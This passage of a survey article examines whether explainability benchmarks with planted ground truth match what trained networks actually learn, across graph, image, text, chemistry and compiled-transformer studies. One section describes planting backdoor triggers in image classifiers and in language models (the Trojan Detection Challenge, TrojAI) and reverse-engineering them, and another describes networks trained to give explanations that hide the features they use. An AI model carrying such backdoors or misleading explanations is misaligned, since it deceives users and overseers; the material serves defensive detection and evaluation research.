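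They then applied two attribution methods, class activation mapping (CAM) and integrated gradients, and compared the results with two answer keys. The planted key contains the nodes of the attached shape. The rival key contains all nodes with degree above 3, because such nodes raise the average. The scores below are AUROCs, which give the probability that the method rates a node in the key as more important than a node outside it. A random method scores about 0.5.

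| Dataset and network | CAM, planted key | CAM, rival key | Integrated gradients, planted key | Integrated gradients, rival key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid, GESN | 0.806 | 1.000 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| BA2grid, GIN | 0.954 | 0.822 | 0.863 | 1.000 |
| BA2grid, GC | 1.000 | 0.731 | 0.904 | 0.952 |
| BA2Motif, GESN | 0.769 | 1.000 | 0.776 | 1.000 |
| BA2Motif, GIN | 0.911 | 0.812 | 1.000 | 0.412 |
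| BA2Motif, GC | 0.843 | 0.965 | 0.893 | 0.958 |
| GridHouse, GESN | 0.696 | 1.000 | 0.777 | 0.987 |
| GridHouse, GIN | 0.903 | 0.847 | 0.834 | 1.000 |
| GridHouse, GC | 0.953 | 0.900 | 0.823 | 1.000 |

For GESN, both methods scored much better against the rival key than against the planted key in all three datasets. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN learned to use the average degree, while the convolutional networks relied more on the planted rule. On HouseColors, where the average degree doesn't help, both methods scored at least 0.947 against the planted key for every network.

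The case for GESN is good, but the evidence that the convolutional networks learned the planted rule is weaker. GC on BA2Motif scores higher against the rival key with both methods. GIN on BA2grid scores higher against the planted key with CAM, but higher against the rival key with integrated gradients. Fontanesi and colleagues suspect that integrated gradients assigns more importance to high-degree nodes whenever the nodes carry no information, whatever the network has learned. If so, the method's perfect scores for GESN are not strong evidence either, and the argument depends mainly on CAM.

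The rival key also matches the rule only roughly. In BA2Motif, the classes differ only in the edge under the roof, and the nodes at its ends usually have a degree of exactly 3, which leaves them out of the key. The high-degree nodes are mostly in the base and occur in both classes. A perfect score against this key shows that importance is greatest at high-degree nodes. A network that adds up degrees would be expected to produce this pattern, but other rules could produce it too.

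The main weakness is that Fontanesi and colleagues inferred the learned rule from explanations, when these benchmarks are supposed to measure whether explanations are reliable. They tested a third method, GNNExplainer, and discarded it as unreliable because most of its scores against the planted key were close to chance, which is another instance of the blame problem. They could have tested the rule directly by adding an edge to the base of a ring graph, which raises its average degree to 2.08 without creating a house, but they report no such test.

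### A direct test with false shapes

In *GNNInterpreter*, Wang and Shen (2022) did test a suspected rule on new graphs. They trained a GNN to recognise four shapes with coloured nodes, including House-X, a house with crossed diagonals. The GNN reached 99.6% test accuracy. Their method generates graphs that a network assigns to a chosen class with high confidence, but the graphs it generated for House-X did not match the real shape.

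From these graphs, Wang and Shen guessed that the network was checking how many neighbours the nodes of each colour had and what colours those neighbours were. They drew eight false shapes that satisfied this looser rule, then attached each one, and the real House-X, to the same 5,000 base graphs. The network classified 99.8% of the graphs with the real shape as House-X, and between 55% and 88% of those with a false shape, depending on the shape.

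The network had clearly learned a looser rule than the planted one, although the test results barely showed this. Wang and Shen's guess was not the complete rule either, because a network following it would have accepted the false shapes as often as the real one. This evidence is stronger than a comparison of explanation scores because it comes from the network's predictions.

### Benchmarks from molecules

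The same problem occurs with real molecules. Many researchers have treated the NO₂ group as the correct explanation in MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. Müller and colleagues point out that every molecule in MUTAG contains this group, so its presence cannot distinguish the classes. They found a simple rule based on counting neighbours that was 89% accurate. They suspect that part of the confusion comes from papers that use a larger dataset, Mutagenicity, but call it MUTAG.

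Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025), in *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks*, tried to ensure that a GNN can at least detect the planted pattern. They use Weisfeiler–Leman colouring, which gives each atom a colour for its element and then repeatedly recolours it based on its neighbours' colours. Ordinary message-passing GNNs cannot distinguish two nodes that always receive the same colour. Their method searches real datasets for a colour that is much more common in one class, removes the molecules that break the pattern, and uses the atoms around that colour as the answer key. In ten of the 15 datasets in the first release, only one class has a planted pattern, so the key doesn't require evidence for the other class, which a network could treat as the default.

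This guarantees that a GNN can learn the pattern, but not that a trained GNN has learned it. The network might use only some of the atoms in the key, or another pattern that also separates the remaining molecules. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) has the same problem. It uses real molecules with known reasons for the labels, but a trained network may not rely on those reasons. *A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers* avoids this problem by grading methods on simple classifiers whose logic the designers know.

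The rankings of methods have varied across these newer tests. Chaszczewicz describes a synthetic benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues on which SubgraphX did best, while gradient-based methods did best on three real datasets. Longa and colleagues found that the best method changed with both the dataset and the type of GNN. If different networks learn different rules, as Fontanesi and colleagues argue, a fixed answer key would produce some of this variation even if the methods were equally faithful everywhere.

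### Networks that explain themselves

Some GNNs produce their own explanations. One part of the network, the extractor, selects a small piece of the graph, and another, the classifier, predicts the class from that piece. Since the prediction depends on the selected piece, one might expect the piece to be a faithful explanation.

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can classify every graph correctly while its explanations never include the nodes that determine the class. In the paper's synthetic dataset, each graph has red and blue nodes, and the class depends on which colour is more common. Each graph also has one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the class. The extractor, which selects the nodes that form the explanation, can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if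 there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier then only has to map violet to one class and green to the other.

Azzolin and colleagues proved that for five existing designs, such a solution can do as well as any other on the training objective. They then trained three types of network on four datasets to give irrelevant explanations, such as background pixels for handwritten digits and punctuation for sentences. In 11 of the 12 cases, the explanations matched the chosen nodes with an F1 score above 0.92. Accuracy was never more than two percentage points below that of normally trained networks.

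In a further experiment, they trained networks to give explanations that closely matched the expected answer but left out attributes the networks also relied on. Such explanations would score highly on a benchmark with planted ground truth.

Azzolin and colleagues used the 12 networks with irrelevant explanations to test measures of faithfulness, since a good measure should reject those explanations. The table gives the percentage of these explanations that each measure rejected, as a range across the three types of network.

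| Measure | What it changes | Coloured nodes | Digits | MUTAG | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | Removes everything outside the explanation | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Fid+ | Removes the explanation | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| RFid− | Removes random edges outside the explanation | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Suf | Replaces the rest with part of another graph | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
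| CF | Changes both parts according to their importance scores | 5–50 | 91–95 | 55–69 | 23–42 |
| EST | Removes many different combinations outside the explanation | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

The failures have understandable causes. Removing edges cannot reveal that a network only counts coloured nodes. Removing everything except the green node leaves no red or blue nodes. The extractor described above selects green in a tie, so the prediction stays the same.

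EST, the measure that Azzolin and colleagues propose, keeps the explanation and tries many ways of removing the rest of the graph. It was the most consistent of the six measures, but with 50 attempts per graph it still failed to reject about half of the irrelevant explanations on the coloured nodes. With more attempts, the share it rejected rose to about 65%. It can also reject a faithful explanation, because an unfamiliar reduced graph may be enough to change the network's prediction.

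Irrelevant explanations also appeared without deliberate manipulation, in networks that Azzolin and colleagues had tuned to give short explanations. One type, SMGNN, classified the coloured-node graphs with 98.9% accuracy, but EST rejected 87% of its explanations. On the digits, SMGNN often highlighted the background. Another type, GSAT, highlighted the digits, and EST rejected only 2% of its explanations. On the sentences, GSAT always returned the whole sentence. EST rejected none of these explanations, because it cannot detect irrelevant material that accompanies the relevant part.

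## Do image, text and tabular models use the features or triggers planted in them?

Researchers in several of the graph studies inferred a network's learned rule from explanations. Some designers of image and text benchmarks instead removed the planted feature, or tested a model trained without it, to check whether the predictions depended on it.

### Pasted objects and inserted words

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a dataset called BAM by pasting objects such as dogs and backpacks into pictures of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 images for each combination of ten objects and ten scenes. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then tested both with part of each image missing.

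| Test images | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10%, so this is strong evidence that one network uses the objects and the other uses the scenes. It doesn't show which part of a dog the object network needs, but BAM's main score doesn't depend on that. Yang and Kim say nobody knows exactly how important a feature is to a network, so they grade only comparisons. They average the importance a method gives the object's pixels in the object network, then subtract the average for the same pixels in the scene network. A method that produces the same map for both networks scores zero.

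Another of BAM's scores is less reliable. It counts a method as wrong if the method gives the pasted object more importance to the scene network than the piece of scene behind it. But removing the objects slightly raised the scene network's accuracy and made it more confident about most images, so the objects did affect its output, by interfering. A method that measures how strongly each region affects the output, in either direction, could be right to highlight them.

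In another experiment, Yang and Kim pasted a dog into every training image of some scene classes, always including bamboo forests. They trained ten networks, increasing the number of classes with the dog from one to ten. They expected the dog to matter less as it appeared in more classes, and a method to give it less importance in each successive network. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points in the networks trained with it in one to six classes, and changed accuracy by at most two points in the rest. This looks more like a single drop than a steady decline. A method that gave the dog equal importance in the first six networks would roughly match these results, but not the expected order.

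Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted features in text. They took film reviews and online comments and added 20% more examples containing invented tokens (units of text), written #0 and #1, which determined the label whatever the rest of the text said. They used three rules:

- With a single token, #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
- With a token in context, #0 and #1 have these meanings only if a third special token is also present.
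- With an ordered pair, both tokens are present and the first one determines the label.

They checked in two ways that the models had learned the rules. On new examples containing the tokens, every model was at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained only on the original data were 50% accurate on the same examples, so the other words did not help. The results were very similar when the tokens contradicted the text's original label. In a related method, Zhou and colleagues randomise the original labels so that the model has to rely on the planted feature.

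These checks are convincing for the single-token rule. For the other two rules, they don't show that a model uses both tokens in the answer key, because every example in the synthetic test set contains the complete pattern. A model would get every answer right if it used only #0 or #1 and ignored the context token, or if it used the first token of an ordered pair without checking for the second. Bastings and colleagues discouraged such shortcuts by inserting one of the special tokens into some of the original training texts without changing the label, but neither check would detect a model that had learned one anyway.

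This could affect the scores. For the two-token rules, a method's precision is the share of its two highest-ranked tokens that are in the answer key. The table shows the precision of four methods on short film reviews, for BERT (a transformer) and an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text in sequence). It includes one version each of integrated gradients and LIME.

| Method | LSTM: single token | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: single token | BERT: context | BERT: ordered pair |
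|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (L2) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

If the gradient method usually found one token and missed the other, its precision on the LSTM would be about 0.5, as observed. It may have overlooked a token that the LSTM used, or the LSTM may have used only one. The other methods found the second token more often, which suggests that the LSTM used it, but those methods are also being tested. A better test would be to delete the context token and see whether the prediction changes.

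### Rendered scenes and synthetic tables

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, relied more on the design of their task. CLEVR is a set of computer-drawn pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders on a grey surface, with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The software that draws each scene can also outline every object exactly. For 39,761 simple questions, the ground truth is a mask of the pixels that belong to the object the question asks about.

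Arras and colleagues made several keys for 100,000 harder questions, which involve comparing or counting objects, because no single key is obviously right. The narrowest key contains only the objects that the question has to single out. For the question "How many objects are to the left of the grey cube?", it contains the cube but not the objects to be counted, which the network presumably also uses. A wider key includes those objects.

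The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues acknowledged that one could still doubt whether it looked mainly at the object each question was about. They argued that a network can find an object's colour only on the object itself, so the ground truth must be right for questions about colour. When they scored the attribution methods on those questions alone, the scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that the network focused on the right object for every type of question.

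This check is circular because it relies on the methods that the benchmark is supposed to test. A method that tended to highlight the object in question regardless of what the network did would also score about the same on both sets of questions. Arras and colleagues had also chosen each method's settings to match the key as closely as possible. Integrated gradients placed 71% of its total importance on the right object with a well-chosen baseline image, but only 27% with a black one.

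Some importance outside the mask may also be correct, since a network looking for the tiny cyan sphere has to rule out the other objects. One could test this by redrawing the scene with the other objects in different colours and checking whether the network's answer changes. Arras and colleagues object to tests that alter images, because the altered images may be unlike anything in the training data, but a redrawn scene would avoid this problem.

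Synthetic tables allow another solution. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, introduced XAI-Bench, a suite of invented datasets whose labels come from a formula. One of its main scores compares an explanation method's output with the trained model's Shapley values instead of using the formula as the answer key, so it doesn't matter whether the model learned the formula.

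Calculating Shapley values requires the model's expected output when some columns are unknown. Real data allow only an estimate of this, often a poor one, but Liu and colleagues can calculate it because they know the distribution of their synthetic data. The approach is practical only for small tables, because a table with D columns has 2ᴰ subsets of columns. Ten columns have 1,024 subsets, and 30 have more than a billion.

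The designer still has to choose between conditional and interventional Shapley values. XAI-Bench supports both, and Liu and colleagues follow Chen and colleagues in recommending interventional values when an explanation has to be true to the model. The score also favours methods designed to approximate Shapley values over methods that define importance differently.

### Near-perfect models that learned the wrong rule

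A chemistry study is one of the clearest examples of models passing their tests without learning the planted rule. In *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2019) invented 16 rules for whether a molecule binds to an imaginary protein. Each rule requires up to four fragments to be present or absent, such as "naphthalene and no primary amine". They labelled real molecules from the ZINC database and trained two types of graph network, convolutional and message passing, on each rule.

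They tried to prevent shortcuts by balancing the data. For a rule with two fragments, a quarter of the molecules had both, a quarter had neither, a quarter had only the first, and a quarter had only the second. Each combination had 1,200 molecules, about a tenth of which they held out for testing.

They then used integrated gradients to score every atom. Their "attribution AUC" is the AUROC of these scores, using the atoms in the planted fragments as the answer key. For rules containing "or", they accepted several answer keys and used the one that gave the highest AUC. The table shows some results from the study's preprint, *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018).

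| Planted rule | Graph convolution: test AUC | Graph convolution: attribution AUC | Message passing: test AUC | Message passing: attribution AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenyl | 0.995 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Naphthalene and no primary amine | 0.999 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Fluoride and unbranched alkane and (primary amine or no alcohol) | 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

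For each type of network, the attribution AUC was below 0.8 on seven of the 16 rules. Either integrated gradients or the networks could have caused these low scores. To find out which, McCloskey and colleagues edited molecules at atoms that integrated gradients had marked as important but that were not part of the rule.

One molecule contained a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl group, as its rule required, and the network gave it a 0.97 probability of binding. But integrated gradients also highlighted other atoms in its rings. McCloskey and colleagues changed those atoms and moved the amine one carbon further away. The new molecule still satisfied the rule, but its probability of binding fell to 0.20. In another case, changing a double bond to a single bond in a group that the rule didn't mention lowered the probability from 0.97 to 0.018. They found at least one such edit for every rule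 without a high attribution AUC.

They also tested a realistic rule, a hypothesis about which fragments make molecules bind to the human protein ADRB2. The rule requires a benzene ring joined by a two-carbon chain to an ionised amine. The network's test AUC was 1.0, but the attribution AUC was only 0.11. Integrated gradients consistently highlighted only the amine. An edited molecule that no longer satisfied the rule still received a binding probability of 0.995, so the network had apparently learned only part of the rule.

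Someone who used these rules as a benchmark would have marked integrated gradients down for highlighting atoms that did affect the predictions. The edits are good evidence that those atoms mattered, whatever one thinks of the attribution method, because they changed the networks' output. However, McCloskey and colleagues looked for such edits by hand in a few molecules per rule. It is hard to say how much better the networks had learned the rules with high attribution AUCs without an equally careful search on those rules.

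A broader test suggests that the planted and learned rules usually agreed. McCloskey and colleagues changed up to two atoms or bonds in each test molecule in nearly every chemically possible way, making the test set about 5,000 times larger. The networks did worse on this set for almost every rule, but only slightly worse for most. The edits that caused errors may therefore be rare, even though the attributions made them easy to find.

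*Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (Sundar and Colwell, 2020) found the same problem in simpler models, including logistic regression, and traced some of it to the data. One of its rules required benzene, an alkyne and a hydroxyl group. Benzene was not among the 20 features most correlated with binding, presumably because many non-binding molecules also contained it. Ethers were among the 20, although they weren't part of the rule, because they often occur with benzene and alkynes.

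Sundar and Colwell then added non-binding molecules that had some but not all of the required fragments. The models missed fewer of the required fragments, but they still used irrelevant ones, and constructed molecules could still fool them. McCloskey and colleagues' balanced data already included such partial matches, so including them does not guarantee that a model learns the planted rule.

Other chemists have compared attributions with evidence about real binding. *Meaningful machine learning models and machine-learned pharmacophores from fragment screening campaigns* (2022) used annotations that experts made before the models were trained. *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs’ Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions* found that highlighted atoms tend to touch the protein. Agreement with such evidence supports both the model and the attribution method, but disagreement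 would not show which of the two is at fault.

### Backdoors as answer keys

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 backdoors in an image classifier with 1,000 classes. For one backdoor, they pasted a smiley emoji into one in every 3,000 training images, relabeled those images "bullfrog", and trained the network further on the whole dataset.

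Casper and colleagues varied each patch's colour and position, added noise, and blurred its edges so that the network would not simply learn to react to sharp edges. Some triggers worked only on one class, such as a green star that made the network classify wallets as orangutans. For these, they also pasted the trigger into images of other classes without changing the label, which taught the network to respond only to the trigger and the class together.

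| Type of trigger | Example | Success rate on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | Jaguar pattern | 82–100% |
| Object that was already in the image | Fork | 31–43% |

Casper and colleagues graded attribution methods only on the patches. They scored each method by the correlation between its map and a ground-truth mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. They tested 16 methods on two networks. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures how the output changes, consistently beat a simple edge detector. Five others beat the edge detector on average, but not by much.

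The success rates show that a whole patch usually sets off the behaviour, but not that the network needs all of it. It might recognise the smiley by its eyes and mouth. A patch of 64 × 64 pixels covers p = 8.2% of an image of 224 × 224 pixels. If the network uses only a share s of the patch, and a perfectly faithful map has the value 1 on those pixels and 0 elsewhere, the map's correlation with the mask is

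r = √[s(1 − p) / (1 − sp)].

| Share of the patch that the network uses | Score of a perfectly faithful map |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 25% | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.30 |

A method that outlined the whole smiley would score 1.00 in every row. One could find the right row by pasting parts of the patch into new images and measuring how often each part works. For triggers that work on only one class, the mask is incomplete even if the network learned exactly what the designers intended, because the mask covers the star but not the wallet, and the trigger works only when both are present.

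Casper and colleagues regard their benchmark as only a partial measure of a method's value. They point out that networks learn backdoors unusually strongly, so finding one may be much easier than finding an ordinary fault.

### Triggers that nobody planted

In their main experiment, Casper and colleagues tested nine methods that don't need an image containing the trigger. These methods construct or search for patterns that make the network give the target answer. People then looked at the patterns and tried to pick the planted trigger from eight options. Even with the best methods, they were right less than half the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

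A pattern could fail this test because it doesn't look like a smiley, yet still make the network output "bullfrog". In a separate experiment with 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes, Casper and colleagues showed how common such unplanted triggers are. For all but one pair, they found an ordinary image that, when pasted as a patch onto at least one picture, changed the network's output from one class to the other. Pictures of cats, for example, made the network classify envelopes as cartons.

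The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 raised the same issue for language models. In *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (NeurIPS, 2023), the organisers described a model with thousands of planted triggers, each of which made it produce a particular text. Participants received the texts and had to work out the triggers. Suri, in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, explains that participants had to identify the exact triggers used in training, and that finding others that worked was not enough.

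The challenge used two scores. Recall measured how similar a participant's triggers were to the planted ones, based on the short token sequences they shared. The "reverse-engineering attack success rate" measured how often the participant's triggers produced the target text, whether or not they resembled the planted ones.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a best recall of about 0.17. Random guesses scored 0.14 through accidental matches, so even the best attempts recovered very little of the planted triggers. Three standard search methods did worse than guessing, with recall of 0.105 to 0.131, and their triggers worked only 3% to 6% of the time. Better methods found triggers that worked far more often, but most of these did not match the planted ones. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) also concludes that high recall was much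 harder to achieve than a high success rate, and that intended and unintended triggers are hard to tell apart.

The number of possible triggers helps explain this. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, strings of ten tokens. If only one in 10³⁰ of them produced the target text, about 10¹⁷ triggers would still work. Participants knew what the triggers did, but could not work out from this which of the working strings the designers had chosen. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* suggests, only as a hypothesis, that the gap between the two scores grows with model size.

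A later contest, on models that write computer code, had the same two scores. *MLRC-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can do machine-learning research, includes a task from this contest. Participants receive examples of malicious code and have to predict the triggers, each at most ten tokens long, that make the model write it.

### How to grade a working trigger

A method may return a string that sets off the behaviour but doesn't resemble the planted trigger. Running the model would confirm that the string has this effect, though it would be wrong to call it the string used in training. Recall tests whether the method found the training string, so it is a poor measure of whether the method describes the model correctly.

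Recall can also penalise a method for returning only the tokens the model uses. If the designer planted ten tokens and the model responds to only four, a method that returns those four has found the learned rule, but its recall is 0.4 because it left out the other six.

The success rate can also mislead, because a good enough search may find a string that produces the target text even in a model without a backdoor. Running the same string on the model from before the backdoor training helps show whether the string's effect depends on the backdoor.

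| What the method found | Resembles the planted trigger? | Works on the backdoored model? | Works on the original model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planted trigger | Yes | Yes | No |
| A side effect of the backdoor training | No | Yes | No |
| A weakness the model already had | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing | No | No | No |

Recall is low in each of the last three rows, even though the second and third describe real properties of the model. Similarly, an auditor of a chat model can find a real fault that its makers did not plant.

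Recall still matters when the purpose is to remove the backdoor, because a company that blocks only an unplanted trigger is still vulnerable to an attacker who knows the planted one. In that case, low recall means the method missed something important, even if every trigger it found was real.

Some tests check only whether a model has a backdoor, so a reconstructed trigger doesn't have to match the planted one. A working trigger in a clean model can still cause a false alarm. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers a US government research programme that ran many rounds of such tests. Methods that reconstruct a trigger performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds, but the report notes that they assume a small, consistent trigger and can struggle when several triggers lead to the same answer. In a 2024 round with language models, two teams separated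 the backdoored models from the clean ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00.

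## Are transformers built from known programs correct by construction?

In the benchmarks described so far, training determined what the network learned, and designers could only test it afterwards. With transformers, designers can start from a program and either compile it into weights or train a network to follow it step by step. A compiled transformer carries out its program, so its planted ground truth is close to certain, whereas a trained one follows the program only as far as the training enforced it. In both cases, the answer key a benchmark derives from the program can be wrong even if the program is right.

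### How Tracr compiles a program

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in its input. Attention layers, which move information between positions, alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which transform the numbers at each position separately. Both kinds of layer add their output to the residual stream.

The compiler described in *Tracr* takes programs in RASP, a small language with one kind of operation for each kind of layer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position, as an MLP does. A select-aggregate operation chooses which positions each position should look at and averages their values, as an attention head does. This program computes, at every position, what share of the tokens so far are "x":

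```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr compiles it in six steps.

1. It turns the program into a graph with the tokens and positions as inputs and one node for each operation.
2. It works out which values each operation can produce, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are finite. For example, is_x can only be 0 or 1.
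3. It translates each operation separately. The comparison with "x" becomes an MLP that acts as a lookup table, and the select-aggregate operation becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns these components to layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for every variable and stacks the components.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

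The compiled model has 14 numbers per position. Twelve represent the input (the token, its position and a constant 1), one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. The table follows the input "x a c x" through the four layers.

| Layer | What it does | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | Nothing | | | | |
| MLP 1 | Writes is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention 2 | Averages is_x over the positions so far and writes frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
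| MLP 2 | Nothing | | | | |

Two layers do nothing because the architecture always starts with attention and pairs each attention layer with an MLP. Attention cannot give a position a weight of exactly zero, so Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100. A position the program did not select then gets about e⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of a selected one, which is negligible.

### Why compiled weights look unnatural

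Tracr reserves a variable's dimensions throughout the network, even in layers that don't need them. Most of the weights are zero, and one can read the variables directly from the residual stream. Ordinary networks compress their variables and probably use the same dimensions for several of them, which researchers call superposition. Gupta and colleagues compared the weights of a compiled frac_prevs model with those of an ordinarily trained transformer for the same task. The KL divergence between the two weight distributions, which is zero when they are identical, was 6.87. When they compared a model trained by their own method with the ordinarily trained transformer, the divergence was 0.16.

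Because compiled models have a tidy layout, the Tracr paper recommends treating tests on them as a minimum standard. It also tries to make the models more realistic by training a matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with a penalty for any change in the final output or any layer's output. This reduced the frac_prevs model from 14 dimensions to six without hurting its performance.

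A program that sorts numbers gave a different result. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The compiled model represents each number's target position with one dimension per possible position, so the third of five positions is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The compressed model seems to store the position as a single number instead. It still computes each target position and then moves the number there, so the program remains a good description of the steps. But the compiler's labels for the dimensions are no longer correct, and a benchmark that used them would penalise a method for finding the new encoding.

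### Training a network to follow a program

The alternative to compiling is interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). The designer first matches each variable in the program with a part of the network. An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces the values in one of these parts with the values it takes on another input, the source. The designer makes the same replacement for the matching variable in the program and trains the network to give the program's answer.

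The paper's smallest example is a network that computes logical AND. Its inputs, p and q, are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two hidden values:

h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q

h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q.

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1, which is correct for all four combinations of inputs. The designer intends h₁ to represent p and h₂ to represent q. If we run the network on the base input p = 0, q = 1 but replace h₁ with its value from the source input p = 1, q = 0, the network adds 0.45 and 0.5, gets 0.95 and outputs "false". The same swap in the program combines a true p with a true q, so the program outputs "true".

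With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two hidden values to swap, there are 32 tests. The network fails six, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%. A single training step raised this to 100%, but h₁ still depended slightly on q, with a weight of 0.05. The tests allow this because they check only the network's final answers.

The loss is the sum, over pairs of base b and source s, of

Loss(program's output after the swap, network's output after the swap).

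Geiger and colleagues proved that if this loss is zero for every pair, the program is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that matching swaps have the same effect in both. But one can usually test only a sample of pairs. The guarantee also doesn't cover parts of the network that the designer didn't match with any variable.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate this gap with a three-component network that should compute 3x + 2 and whose circuit contains only the first component. Suppose the first component outputs 3x + 2, the second adds x and the third subtracts x. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the first component gives 17 + 1 − 1 = 17, as the program requires, so IIT detects no error. But swapping the second gives 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 instead of 5, so the second component affects the output even though it is not in the circuit.

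To prevent this, they developed strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which has three loss terms.

| Loss term | What the training swaps | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange | A component in the circuit | The output changes as it would in the program |
| Strictness | A component outside the circuit | The output stays correct |
| Behaviour | Nothing | The network gives the right answers in normal use |

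Gupta and colleagues used SIIT to build InterpBench, a set of 86 small transformers. For 85 of them, the reference circuit comes from a program that Tracr compiled. For the other, it is a simplified version of a circuit that human analysts had proposed for GPT-2. Most of the transformers have more attention heads than their program needs, so some heads lie outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues first evaluated the model with the simplified GPT-2 circuit and 16 of the others. They trained those 16 until each one passed every interchange and strictness test on validation data. They later added the remaining 69, using a revised version of SIIT.

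### Do the components outside the circuit matter?

Gupta and colleagues tested this by replacing the output of one component at a time and counting how often the network's answer changed. When they used the component's output on another input (resampling), the median effect of components outside the circuit was zero in every model, and the largest was a change in 9% of answers. Several components outside the circuit had much larger effects in models trained with ordinary IIT. Replacing a component's output with its average gave similar results to resampling.

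Replacing outputs with zeros gave a different result. In a model that compares the shares of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of the answers, and zeroing at least one such component changed all of them. Gupta and colleagues note that this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", but also that many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

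One explanation is that the strictness loss allows a component outside the circuit to add a constant to the residual stream. Swapping inputs leaves the constant unchanged, but setting it to zero removes something the later layers depend on. The same thing can happen in ordinary language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen3 model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but giving them values from other questions had almost no effect, because their values hardly varied between questions. Such a component is idle in the sense that it carries no information about the input, but the model would not work properly without it.

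A second problem appears when all the components outside the circuit change at once. The table shows the resulting accuracy for some of the 16 models.

| Task | All outside components set to their average | All outside components set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "x" tokens so far (frac_prevs) | 0% | 13.1% |
| Copy the input | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| Repeat tokens in a growing pattern | 64.1% | 64.1% |
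| Remove consecutive duplicates | 82.9% | 52.7% |
| Detect spam keywords | 100% | 99.5% |

Gupta and colleagues point out that frac_prevs outputs a number, which they counted as wrong if it changed by 0.05 or more. With a tolerance of 0.25, accuracy after averaging rises from zero to 84.1%. But the correct output is a fraction between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.25 is large. The other tasks in the table have discrete answers, so a strict tolerance can't explain their errors. Half of the 14 models with discrete answers fell below 90% accuracy after averaging.

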